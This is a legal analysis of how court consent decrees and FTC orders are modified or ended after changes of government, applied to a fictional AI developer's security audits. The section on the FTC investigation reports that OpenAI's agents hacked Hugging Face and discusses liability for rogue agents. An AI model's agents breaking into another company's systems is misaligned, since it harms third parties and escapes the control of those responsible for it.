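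A change in facts can satisfy the first step if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unchanged would harm the public interest. Inconvenience is not enough. A foreseeable change can qualify, but a party that actually anticipated the change when it signed faces a heavy burden. It must convince the judge that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply, and should still get relief.

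When the law changes, the Court said, a judge must modify a decree if federal law now forbids something it requires, and may modify it if the law now allows what the decree was meant to prevent. A decision that only clarifies the law does not automatically reopen settlements, because people often settle to avoid having a court decide exactly what the law requires. But such a decision can support modifying a decree if the parties signed because they misunderstood the law.

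At the second step, the judge asks only whether the proposal solves the problem the change created. A defendant cannot use a rise in inmate numbers to reduce every other promise to the legal minimum. The Court sent the sheriff's request back to the trial judge to reconsider under this test.

### What an election counts for

*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) shows that predictable costs and expected legal changes are weak grounds for lifting an injunction. In 1985 the Supreme Court had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. The city then spent more than $100 million on alternatives, such as classrooms in vans. When the school board asked to have the resulting injunction lifted, the Court held that the expense was not a new fact, because everyone had foreseen it. It also held that the law had not changed merely because five justices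 had said they wanted to reconsider the 1985 decision. The Court lifted the injunction only because its later rulings had undermined that decision. By the same reasoning, a president's statement that AI audits are bad policy would not count as a change in law.

In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), Texas had agreed to a decree on health care for poor children that required more than the Medicaid statute did. The state then argued that federal judges could not enforce the extra terms unless it was also breaking federal law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, but it showed new officials more sympathy by warning that decrees could deprive them of their powers. It said that judges should return control to the state promptly once a decree had achieved its goals. In *From Status to Contract and Back Again*, Sandler and Schoenbrod (2007) welcomed the warning because they want judges to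 let officials change a decree whenever the officials have a reasonable justification. They also report that the lower courts mostly ignored the warning. When *Frew* went back to the lower courts, the appeals court refused to defer to Texas or end the decree.

The Court went further in *Horne v. Flores* (2009). A judge had found in 2000 that Arizona was not adequately funding lessons for children learning English, and state legislative leaders and the schools superintendent later asked for relief. By five votes to four, the Court told the lower courts to consider whether the state was now complying with federal law in some other way, even if it had not raised spending as those courts wanted. The majority worried that long-running orders "bind state and local officials to the policy preferences of their predecessors". Kelley writes in *Saving 60(b)(5)* that the decision made it easier for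 state and local institutions to get relief.

An Illinois case shows how far judges can take this reasoning. A 1972 decree barred the state's governors from hiring or firing most employees for political reasons. In 2014 the plaintiffs alleged that the transportation department was evading the decree by hiring people into exempt posts and then transferring them to ordinary ones. Governor J.B. Pritzker asked in 2020 to end the decree. The trial judge refused, partly because the state had not finished carrying out its own reforms, but an appeals court released the governor in 2022. It noted that the last significant violations were nearly a decade old and that the reforms had reduced the risk of more. It also said continued supervision would violate the principle that states govern themselves.

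The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Shakman v. Pritzker*, objects that this last argument would justify ending almost any decree against a state. It also cites a news report that Pritzker had hired 35 people from a list kept by a powerful legislator. Even so, the decree lasted half a century, under many governors.

Public officials were the defendants in all four of these cases. Under *Rufo*, judges defer even to officials only on how to carry out a change once the judge has decided that one is justified, not on whether circumstances have changed enough. Larkspur has little claim even to that limited deference, since its decree does not restrict an elected government. Sandler and Schoenbrod, who would free governments from decrees quite readily, see less reason to free companies. They argue that private defendants usually fight terms that are too broad, and that those who promise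 too much bear the loss themselves.

An election matters to a company under a consent decree because the winners can pass a statute or take the company's side in court, but the election itself is not a change in fact or law.

### Does Rufo apply to companies?

*Rufo* concerned a jail, and the Supreme Court did not overrule *Swift*, so appeals courts had to decide which test applied to private defendants. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb 1997) collects their early rulings.

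| Appeals court | Who was under the order | Did the court apply *Rufo*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Circuit, 1992 | C.R. Bard, which had agreed not to infringe a patent on Gore-Tex material | No | No change, though a new statute allowed some of the conduct |
| Seventh Circuit, 1994 | A shareholder who could not serve on a company's board because of ties to a competitor | Yes | Change allowed, because Congress had narrowed the ban |
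| First Circuit, 1995 | A party to a private commercial dispute | It treated *Rufo* and *Swift* as answers to different facts | No change |
| Third Circuit, 1995 | Labor unions under a ban on secondary boycotts, which put pressure on an employer's business partners | Yes | No change, because the new conditions were not unforeseen |
| Second Circuit, 1995 | Eastman Kodak | Yes, but it also asked whether the decrees had served their purpose | Decrees ended |
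| D.C. Circuit, 1995 | AT&T | Yes, but it also asked whether the change would defeat the decree's purpose | Change allowed |

The choice of test mattered less than the table might suggest, because in both antitrust cases the courts adopted *Rufo* but kept *United Shoe*'s question about purpose. Goldfarb thought this was the right question and wanted courts to say so plainly. He argued that the government would have less reason to settle if a company could escape a decree whenever its market changed. Only two appeals courts had considered *Rufo* in antitrust cases when he wrote, so judges have plenty of room to read the test differently.

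Kodak's case shows how much depends on the trial judge's view of the facts. Decrees from 1921 and 1954 stopped the company from selling film under other firms' labels and from tying film sales to developing. Kodak still had 67% of the American film market, and the trial judge found that half of American consumers would buy its film whatever the price. But he found that the relevant market was the whole world, where Kodak faced enough competition. The appeals court accepted that finding over the government's objections and ended the decrees. Goldfarb cites a news report that Kodak controlled nearly 80% of wholesale photofinishing by June 1996, up from the 70% in the trial court's findings.

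Older pollution cases are a closer match for a safety decree. Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel had agreed to limit emissions from a plant. A trial judge relieved it of part of that duty, but an appeals court held that this was an error, according to ELR's *United States v. Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corp* (1987). The next year, according to ELR's *United States v. Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corp* (1988), the same court ruled that neither the plant's sale to new owners nor the steel industry's economic needs justified changing the decree. Both rulings came before *Rufo*, but they suggest how a judge might respond to a developer that wants relief because its industry is under economic pressure.

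### When nobody objects

All of this assumes that someone opposes the change. If the government and the company agree, the judge's job is quite different.

The leading cases come from the breakup of AT&T. A 1982 decree separated the company from its local telephone businesses, which became seven regional companies, and barred those companies from several other lines of business. The Justice Department promised to report every three years on whether the restrictions were still necessary (Williams, 1993, *United States v. Western Electric Co*). In 1987 it proposed lifting some of them. Reagan was president both then and when the government obtained the restrictions, so a government can change its position without a change of president.

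Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1990), if no party to the decree objects to a change, the judge must approve it when the result is "within the zone of settlements consonant with the public interest today". The D.C. Circuit later explained that, in practice, the judge should approve the change unless it would be certain to lessen competition. The Justice Department said in a 1999 filing that the question is not what the judge thinks would serve the public best.

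In July 1991 Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the AT&T decree, let the regional companies sell information services, though he made clear that he would have kept the ban if he had been free to use his own judgment. A judge who believed that Larkspur's audits were valuable might likewise have to let them end.

A single qualified opponent can change the test a court applies. When AT&T wanted to buy McCaw, then the country's largest cellular company, the Justice Department supported the necessary change to the decree, but BellSouth, one of the seven regional companies, opposed it. Greene therefore required AT&T to satisfy *Rufo*, and at first turned it down because it had not seriously tried. AT&T tried again with better evidence and won. BellSouth had not signed the original settlement, but the decree had created it and still restricted it. Few outsiders have such a strong connection to a decree.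 In the Nextel case, the Justice Department argued that another company's creditors had no right to intervene.

The Nextel case also shows that the government can negotiate a narrower change when a company asks to end a decree. Nextel asked a judge to end its decree entirely. The Justice Department replied that this would not serve the public interest given the state of competition, and the two sides agreed on a narrower change just before the hearing. The department then invited public comments and received ten before asking the court to approve the change.

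Goldfarb describes two views of consent decrees that help explain these rules. If a decree is a contract, a company should not escape a promise because it has become expensive, but two parties who both want to cancel a contract normally can. If it is an act of the court, the judge has more freedom to help a struggling company, but also more reason to resist when both sides want out. A safety decree would probably last longest if judges treated it as a contract when the company alone asked to change or end it, and as a court order when the government joined the request. Antitrust courts have been fairly willing to treat decrees as contracts when the company asks alone, but reluctant to treat them as court orders when the government agrees.

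It is uncertain how far the public-interest test extends beyond antitrust. Judges know roughly how to assess whether a change would reduce competition, but they have no established way to assess whether dropping an audit would make AI models less safe. Lawyers for a government friendly to the developer could also argue that the plaintiff has "released" the judgment under the first part of Rule 60(b)(5), and that the judge therefore need not decide what is equitable.

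The parties can write a stricter test into the decree. One clause of the AT&T decree allowed certain changes only if there was no substantial possibility that they would impede competition. Judge Silberman noted that in a later dispute over call signaling, the regional companies and the government jointly argued for applying the "more permissive" test for unopposed changes instead. A clause requiring Larkspur to prove that ending the audits would not increase the risk of theft would at least give the judge a written standard to cite.

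### Before a judge has signed

A settlement is much easier to abandon before it becomes a judgment. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff can drop a federal case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. After that, the plaintiff can still do so if every party that has appeared signs the dismissal. Suppose an outgoing administration signs a decree with Larkspur in December and the judge has not entered it by Inauguration Day. The new officials and Larkspur can end the case with a short filing, without showing that anything has changed.

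A first voluntary dismissal normally leaves the next government free to sue again, provided the deadline for the claim has not passed. A dismissal "with prejudice" gives up the claim for good, so an administration that wants to protect Larkspur from its successors would choose that kind.

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 bear on whether a government could revive a case that its predecessor dropped. In *Waetzig v. Halliburton Energy Services*, the Court unanimously held that Rule 60(b) can apply to a case that the plaintiff voluntarily dismissed without prejudice. But in *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman*, the Court emphasized that the rule's catch-all ground requires extraordinary circumstances. A new attorney general's disagreement with the last one's deliberate decision to drop a case would probably not qualify.

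Some parties settle by private contract and then dismiss the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) that a federal court does not automatically keep the power to enforce such a contract. The dismissal order must include the settlement's terms or state that the court keeps jurisdiction. Otherwise, Larkspur's promise to hire auditors would be closer to a memorandum of understanding than to a decree.

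Federal antitrust settlements must go through an extra review under the Tunney Act of 1974. The government must publish a proposed decree, explain it and take comments for 60 days. The judge must then decide whether entering the decree is in the public interest. Outsiders can object during this process, but the judge has limited power to demand better terms. In *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (1995), a trial judge refused to enter a decree. An appeals court reversed that decision, partly because the judge had looked into conduct that the government had not challenged.

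Tunney Act review also takes time, and the government usually reserves the right to withdraw its consent before the judge enters the decree. If officials settle an antitrust case shortly before leaving office, the next administration could withdraw from the settlement during the review. The Act does not cover consumer protection cases, so an AI safety decree that settles a deception claim could avoid the delay, but the public would have no statutory right to comment.

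### Three motions from Larkspur

Suppose a federal judge entered Larkspur's decree three years ago to settle the government's claim that the company had deceived customers about its security.

In the first version, Larkspur alone asks the court for relief from the decree, and the government opposes the request. If Larkspur argues that its competitors train their models without waiting for auditors, it would probably lose, because it knew when it signed that the decree would bind no one else. It would have a stronger argument if it could show that the audits no longer fit the way it works. If it had replaced a few large training runs a year with dozens of smaller ones that still triggered the audit requirement, compliance might have become substantially more onerous in a way that neither side expected. But the second step of *Rufo* would limit the relief Larkspur could get. The judge could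 move the audits to a fixed schedule without changing their content.

To end the audits altogether, Larkspur would want to argue that they had achieved their purpose, perhaps by pointing to three clean reports in a row. The government would answer that security was good because the audits continued. Neither claim is easy to prove without stopping the audits, so a cautious judge might order less frequent audits first.

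The government can prepare for this dispute when it drafts the decree. Under *Rufo*, a party that anticipated a change faces a heavy burden if it later asks the court to modify the decree because of that change. The decree could therefore have Larkspur acknowledge that competitors may never face audits, that training methods will change, and that federal policy may turn against the requirement. It could also state a precise purpose, such as "preventing theft of model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is harder to declare achieved than "improving security".

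In the second version, the new administration joins Larkspur's motion. They argue in a short brief that the audits slow American AI development and that the market now rewards good security. The judge could ask for evidence, invite outside experts to file briefs, or hold a hearing. But if she followed the antitrust cases, she would grant the motion unless the result was clearly outside the public interest, and no party would have told her it was. Larkspur's chances would be much better than in the first version, even with identical facts.

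The third version depends on what the new statute says. If the decree had enforced a federal audit requirement that Congress then repealed, *System Federation* would strongly favor Larkspur, even if the government objected. But this decree rests on a claim of deception. A statute that only allows developers to train models without audits does not make it legal to lie about security, and training without an audit may never have been illegal for anyone except Larkspur. The government could argue that the audits are still a reasonable remedy for the original deception, since parties to a settlement may agree to more than the law requires. It could cite the Federal Circuit's Gore-Tex decision, while Larkspur could cite the Seventh Circuit's decision about the shareholder.

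Congress could avoid the argument by naming the decrees it wants to end or by forbidding courts to require such audits. It did something similar with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which replaced the AT&T decree's restrictions so thoroughly that some people called it the "Judge Greene Retirement Act", as Goldfarb notes. In April of that year, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ended the decree in *United States v. Western Electric Company* (1996), effective 8 February, the day the act became law.

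## How can the FTC cancel its own orders?

A company needs a judge's approval to end a consent decree, even when the government agrees. An FTC consent order is easier to end because the FTC can cancel it itself. In December 2025, two commissioners used this power to lift a ban that the previous majority had imposed on an AI company a year earlier.

### The procedure

Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission change or set aside a final order if changed conditions of fact or law require it, or if the public interest does. The Commission must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Separate agency rules cover changes the company requests and changes the Commission proposes.

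A company can petition the FTC under Rule 2.51 to change or cancel an order. It can try to show that new facts or laws have made the order unnecessary, unfair or harmful, or that a change would serve the public interest, for example because a more efficient method would achieve the same purpose. A disadvantage against competitors is not enough to meet the public-interest ground. Some people had thought it was, so the FTC (2000) reworded that ground to focus on how the public would benefit. The public has 30 days to comment on a petition, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives the FTC 120 days from the filing to decide.

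Companies rarely ask the FTC to change or cancel an order. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, found only three petitions since 1995 from companies under the agency's own consumer protection orders. Both authors defend companies against the FTC and want shorter orders, but their AOL example does make the process look demanding. AOL, the internet provider, had to mail a notice to customers who called to cancel and then agreed to stay. It asked to confirm their consent digitally instead, as its settlements with several states already required. The FTC would not support the change without detailed economic data, and AOL withdrew its petition. The FTC granted part of General Nutrition Company's petition. Only Sears got everything it asked for, after arguing that an order about tracking software also covered all its ordinary phone apps.

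The Commission can change or cancel an order on its own initiative under Rule 3.72(b). It serves the company with an order to show cause, which explains the proposed change and gives the company 30 days to answer with any objections. If the answer raises no factual dispute, the commissioners can decide without a hearing. They can also use this power to make an order stricter. The FTC (2024) ruled that it could do so to a consent order over Meta's objection.

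If the company consents to the change, it can waive these steps, because they exist to protect it. The commissioners then only have to vote. No judge has to approve the change, since none approved the original order. The FTC Act lets a company appeal after the Commission reopens its order, but a company that consented has no reason to. A consumer group could try to sue under general administrative law, but it would have to show that losing the order injured it, which is difficult when an order protects the public at large.

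Some FTC settlements have more protection. Villafranco and deLorimier note that since the 1980s the agency has increasingly filed its settlements in federal court, where they become court orders, usually with no end date. To end one, the Commission has to ask a judge under Rule 60(b)(5). The antitrust cases suggest that the judge would usually agree if nobody objected, but the Commission would at least have to justify ending the order to someone outside the agency. A majority that wants its audits of Larkspur to outlast its time in office should therefore file the settlement in federal court.

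### The ban on Rytr's review generator

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 uses, such as drafting emails and blog posts. One feature wrote customer reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature could produce an unlimited number of detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the complaint did not allege that any Rytr review had appeared online.

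The FTC argued that Rytr gave its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, a theory that can make a supplier liable for its customers' deception. It also argued that the feature was an unfair practice because it could flood the market with false reviews and had almost no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

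Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that selling a tool is not illegal just because someone might use it for fraud, and warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Holyoak wrote that a finding of unfairness requires proof of harm, not speculation. The other three commissioners approved the final order on 16 December 2024, five weeks before President Trump's inauguration.

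Trump made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and to seek changes to "any that unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reported that more than a dozen were under review. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains that the plan also covered investigations begun under President Biden.

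On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, which had lasted a year and six days. Rytr consented and waived its procedural rights.

### Did Rytr break the law?

The commissioners gave two reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The first was that the complaint did not describe a violation of the FTC Act. They listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

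1. The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr had not written deceptive marketing, and an honest customer could use the feature to draft a truthful review. The complaint mentioned users who generated thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published the reviews. The commissioners rejected the unfairness theory because the complaint did not show that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury.

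This is a serious legal argument, and the dissenters made it before they had the votes to act on it. If possible misuse were enough to justify banning a product, the FTC could ban word processors. An agency also has good reason not to enforce an order it believes has no legal basis.

The main factual reply is that one person used Rytr to write 83,000 reviews of moving services. It is hard to think of an honest reason to do that, so Rytr arguably had reason to suspect fraud. The complaint may also have understated the evidence. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to issue a complaint, and if the company settles immediately, the agency never has to prove its case or fill in missing facts.

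A second reply is that Rytr could have refused to sign. Under *Rufo*, even a new ruling that clarified the law would not automatically reopen a consent decree. The commissioners did not claim that the facts or the law had changed since 2024. They relied on the public-interest ground, citing a 1967 appeals court decision for the view that reopening an order requires no "higher standard of public interest" than issuing it. If that is right, a new majority can cancel a settlement only because it would have voted against it.

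### Did the ban hold back innovation?

The commissioners' second reason was that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Action Plan and an executive order Trump signed in January 2025. The general concern is reasonable, since Villafranco and deLorimier argue that regulators who write an order before they understand a new technology may tie a company to requirements that make little sense later. The ban on Rytr was also broad, since it stopped the company from helping customers write truthful reviews as well as false ones.

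But the commissioners offered no evidence of how large the burden was, such as an estimate of the business Rytr had lost, and the ban affected one of more than 40 uses. They reasoned that the order unduly burdened innovation because Rytr had broken no law. Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* questions whether the executive order applies to existing consent orders. The Action Plan explicitly covers them, but a White House plan cannot amend the FTC Act, so the commissioners could treat the burden on innovation only as one part of the public interest.

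Suppose Larkspur's audits came from an FTC order based on a detailed complaint that the company had lied to customers about its security. The first reason would not help Larkspur get the order canceled, because lying to customers clearly violates the Act. The second might, because the audits do slow the company down. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Biden, told Bloomberg Law that any company with a lawyer could argue that even an investigation impedes AI innovation. In Rytr's case the second reason depended on the first, so it remains unclear whether the Commission would cancel a legally sound order for the sake of innovation.

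### The Exxon order

Earlier in 2025, the FTC had set aside an order unrelated to AI. In May 2024, when Exxon was buying the oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources, the agency alleged that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, had tried to coordinate oil output with competitors. It said a seat on Exxon's board would give him a larger platform to do so. Exxon agreed to keep him off its board, and to bar most other Pioneer employees and directors from it for five years. The outgoing majority approved the final order days before the inauguration, and Ferguson and Holyoak dissented again.

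Sheffield petitioned in March 2025 to have the order lifted, and the FTC received more than 3,000 comments. It denied his petition because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the request, but voted 3–0 to set the order aside with Exxon's consent. The commissioners found that the complaint had not alleged that the purchase would harm competition, and concluded that keeping the restrictions would damage the agency's credibility.

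The Commission cited no AI policy in that case. Its view that the original complaint was legally inadequate was enough to cancel the order. Both orders were also politically weak because a majority had finalized them in its last weeks, over the objections of commissioners who were about to take control, and neither company wanted to keep its order.

### How typical is the Rytr reversal?

Before 2025, the FTC rarely cancelled its own orders. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) reports that in 25 years the agency had reopened decisions on its own initiative only "a handful of times", nearly always to modify an order rather than cancel it. Hogan Lovells doesn't list the cases, but Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official, also told Bloomberg Law that such reopenings were rare. Advertising Law Updates' *No More Rytr's Block* (2025) reports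 that the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, though this is the author's own count and may include reopenings requested by petition.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI orders survived the Action Plan review. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first action under the plan, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the FTC has set aside another AI order because of the plan. If it hasn't, the review has cancelled at most one order in 13. That is much lower than the publicity around Rytr might suggest, although the FTC can also stop enforcing an order without cancelling it.

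A late order can survive if the incoming chairman agreed with it. The outgoing Commission finalized its order against DoNotPay on 17 January 2025, even closer to the inauguration than the Rytr order. DoNotPay had advertised its AI service as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for its claims about what the service could do. Ferguson had supported the case, and the FTC cited it in the Rytr decision as an example of enforcement that would continue.

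Citing the president's policies does not always persuade the FTC to cancel an order. The chief executive of SpyFone, a defunct spyware company, pointed to Trump's deregulatory efforts when he asked the agency to lift a 2021 order. The FTC refused in December 2025, the same month it released Rytr from its order.

In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had amended orders under his leadership only when companies made a "solid argument that the order was lawless". X, formerly Twitter, had a petition pending at the time. Ferguson had also asked his staff to reconsider the default 20-year term for orders, which he thinks is too long for many legitimate businesses. Some of the orders he has issued are already shorter. Future orders may therefore expire before a hostile majority needs to cancel them.

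### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms. The statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court upheld in 1935. A new president could choose the chair immediately, but often had to wait for a vacancy before his appointees had the votes to cancel an order. Until then, commissioners from the other party could block changes, and afterward they could still dissent.

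In March 2025 Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, arguing that the limit on the president's power to remove them was unconstitutional. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. The Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. He reasoned that the FTC exercises that power when it issues rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. Justice Sotomayor dissented, writing that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the decision unsettled more than a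 century of practice.

The dispute over who can fire commissioners also affects how long their orders last. A new president can now, on the first day in office, dismiss everyone who would vote to keep an order. Slaughter and Bedoya, both Democrats, had voted for the Rytr ban, and Holyoak had left the agency by December 2025. If the two Democrats had still been there, the vote could have been 2–2, and the ban would have stayed in force at least until a fifth commissioner arrived. The Exxon order would probably have ended anyway, by three votes to two. So the old protection could delay a reversal but not prevent one indefinitely.

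The president's new power also makes it easier to weaken orders than to strengthen them. If a president who favors deregulation replaces the commissioners, the new ones can release a willing company from its order with a single vote. If the next president wants stricter terms, new commissioners must serve an order to show cause, hear the company's objections and perhaps defend the result in court. Over several changes of government, FTC orders could become weaker even if the two parties won equally often.

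Congress could slow such reversals. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present or a supermajority to approve a decision. If cancelling an order required four votes, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party, as long as the rule limiting each party to three seats survives. But the president could veto such a bill, and Justice Gorsuch predicted in his concurring opinion that presidents would resist losing regulatory power.

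### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

Within a year of the Rytr decision, the FTC, under the same chairman, was investigating the leading AI developers. The agency launched the investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July.

Ferguson explained his view of such incidents at a Reuters event on 25 September, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC would enforce the ones it had. He compared an AI agent to any other tool, saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what should happen to the tool. He also objected to language that treats agents as people, because he saw it as a way for companies to avoid liability.

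News of the investigation broke on 30 September, a day after AI companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry reportedly also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before the agency decides whether to bring a case. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and also planned to make top executives testify. As of early December, it had announced no complaint or settlement with either company.

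Ferguson can defend this investigation without giving up his position on Rytr. Rytr's customers decided what to do with the reviews, but OpenAI itself was running the agents that hacked Hugging Face. The request for marketing materials also suggests the FTC is looking for ordinary deception, such as false assurances about safety. A harder case would be a customer's agent that causes harm nobody intended. Ferguson's comparison with a tool could make the customer responsible, while the Rytr decision would protect the developer unless it had reason to expect the misuse.

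Some experts doubt that current US law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are a poor fit because the main federal one applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. The FTC's task is easier in one respect, since it does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. But it would still need to show a misleading claim or a substantial injury to consumers, and the best-known victim so far is another company.

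Any consent orders from this investigation would have an advantage that Rytr's lacked, because Ferguson would have voted for them. A Democratic majority at the FTC would probably want to keep them too. The greater risk might come from President Trump, whose administration went from cancelling an AI order to investigating AI companies in less than a year and could change course again. The companies would presumably agree to be released from the orders, and after *Slaughter* the president could remove any commissioner who voted against releasing them.

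## What did long FTC orders achieve at Facebook, Twitter and Google?

The Rytr order lasted a year. The FTC's privacy orders against Twitter, Google and Facebook date from 2011 and 2012, and each company is still under its original order or a stricter replacement. The orders required each company to stop misleading users about their data, run a program to protect it, and hire an outside assessor to review the program every two years. The assessments resemble the audits that Larkspur, the fictional developer, must pass, so these orders offer some evidence of how such a duty works over several changes of government.

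| Date | President | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Obama | Twitter's first order |
| October 2011 | Obama | Google's order |
| July 2012 | Obama | Facebook's first order |
| August 2012 | Obama | Google agrees to pay $22.5 million for a breach |
| July 2019 | Trump | Facebook agrees to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms, which take effect in April 2020 |
| May 2022 | Biden | Twitter pays $150 million and accepts a stricter order |
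| May 2023 | Biden | The FTC proposes to tighten Facebook's order again |
| November 2023 | Biden | Judges reject challenges from both Facebook and Twitter |
| January 2025 | Biden | The FTC rules that it may change Facebook's order over the company's objection |
| May 2025 | Trump | An appeals court revives Facebook's challenge |
| May 2026 | Trump | Twitter, now called X, asks the FTC to end its order |

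### Why the orders stayed in force

As of early December 2026, no FTC majority is known to have released any of the three companies. Republican commissioners approved Facebook's $5 billion settlement, and the two Democrats voted against it because they wanted tougher terms. In 2022, under Democratic chair Lina Khan, both Republican commissioners supported the new Twitter order. By contrast, the FTC approved the Rytr and Exxon orders over the objections of commissioners who were about to take control. Support from both parties probably protected the privacy orders more than their legal form did.

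Breaches also made the orders last longer. The 20-year term of an FTC order usually restarts if the government sues the company for violating the order. Google's order would have ended in October 2031, but because of the 2012 case it should run until August 2032. Facebook's replacement order runs until 2040 and Twitter's until 2042. A company that broke its order every decade or so could remain under one indefinitely.

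### Google's breach in the first year

The FTC's order against Google arose from Buzz, a social network that had exposed some Gmail users' contacts. Google was breaking the order within months, according to the FTC. The company had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would block Google's advertising cookies, small files that can track a person across websites. Google then bypassed those settings. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million, then the largest civil penalty for breaching an FTC order, without admitting liability.

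The FTC is not known to have penalized Google under that order again, but Google may not have always complied with it. In 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 state attorneys general that it kept recording users' locations after they thought they had turned tracking off. The 2011 order forbade Google to mislead users about their control over personal data, so the FTC could plausibly have brought a similar case itself.

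### Facebook's 5 billion dollar settlement

Facebook's first order settled claims that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. According to the complaint, photos remained accessible after users had deleted their accounts. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* notes that Facebook denied wrongdoing but gave up its right to challenge the order.

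In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. The FTC investigated and alleged several breaches of the order. Facebook had promised to stop giving app developers data about their users' friends, but many developers kept getting it. When developers broke Facebook's privacy rules, the company went easier on those that brought in a lot of revenue. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had broken the law by collecting phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it used them for advertising.

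The 2019 settlement required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. The company had to supervise outside apps more closely and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Facebook, by then called Meta. It alleged that the company's privacy program still had serious weaknesses and that its messaging app for children had let them talk to people their parents had not approved. Under the proposal, Meta could make only very limited use of data from users under 18 and could not release any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps.

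That last term closely resembles Larkspur's audit requirement, since the company would need an outsider's approval before releasing its next product. More than three years later, the term has not taken effect.

### Is a settlement a bargain that the FTC cannot change?

Meta's main objection is that it had made a deal in which it paid $5 billion and accepted new duties, and the government settled its claims in return. Under ordinary contract law, one party cannot rewrite an agreement without the other's consent. Meta argued that if the FTC could add whatever it liked three years later, the government's side of the bargain would be "illusory and valueless".

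Meta supported this by arguing that the agency's power to change orders under the FTC Act covers only orders issued after a hearing. A consent order involves no hearing, so in Meta's view the FTC's authority came entirely from the company's consent. Facebook had expressly accepted later changes in its 2011 agreement, but the 2020 documents did not repeat that clause. At a hearing before the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer James Rouhandeh said one had to assume the omission was intentional.

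The FTC rejected these arguments on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Trump's inauguration. It read the statute as covering every order issued under that section of the Act, whether or not there had been a hearing. It said Meta's reading would leave the agency with no authority to issue consent orders. It also found that the 2011 agreement was still in effect and that Meta had therefore agreed to later changes.

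Even without that agreement, the FTC considered itself more than a party to a contract, because Congress had told it to protect the public. Meta would keep what it had paid for, since the government could not sue over claims the settlement had released. The FTC could add duties for the future only if changed conditions or the public interest required them, and Meta could appeal.

The FTC has the better reading of the statute, but it has rarely used this power. Meta said the agency had never reopened a consent order when the company opposed the change. The FTC answered with examples, the most recent from 1974. A company that settled in 2019 could reasonably have thought the FTC was unlikely to reopen the order over its objection.

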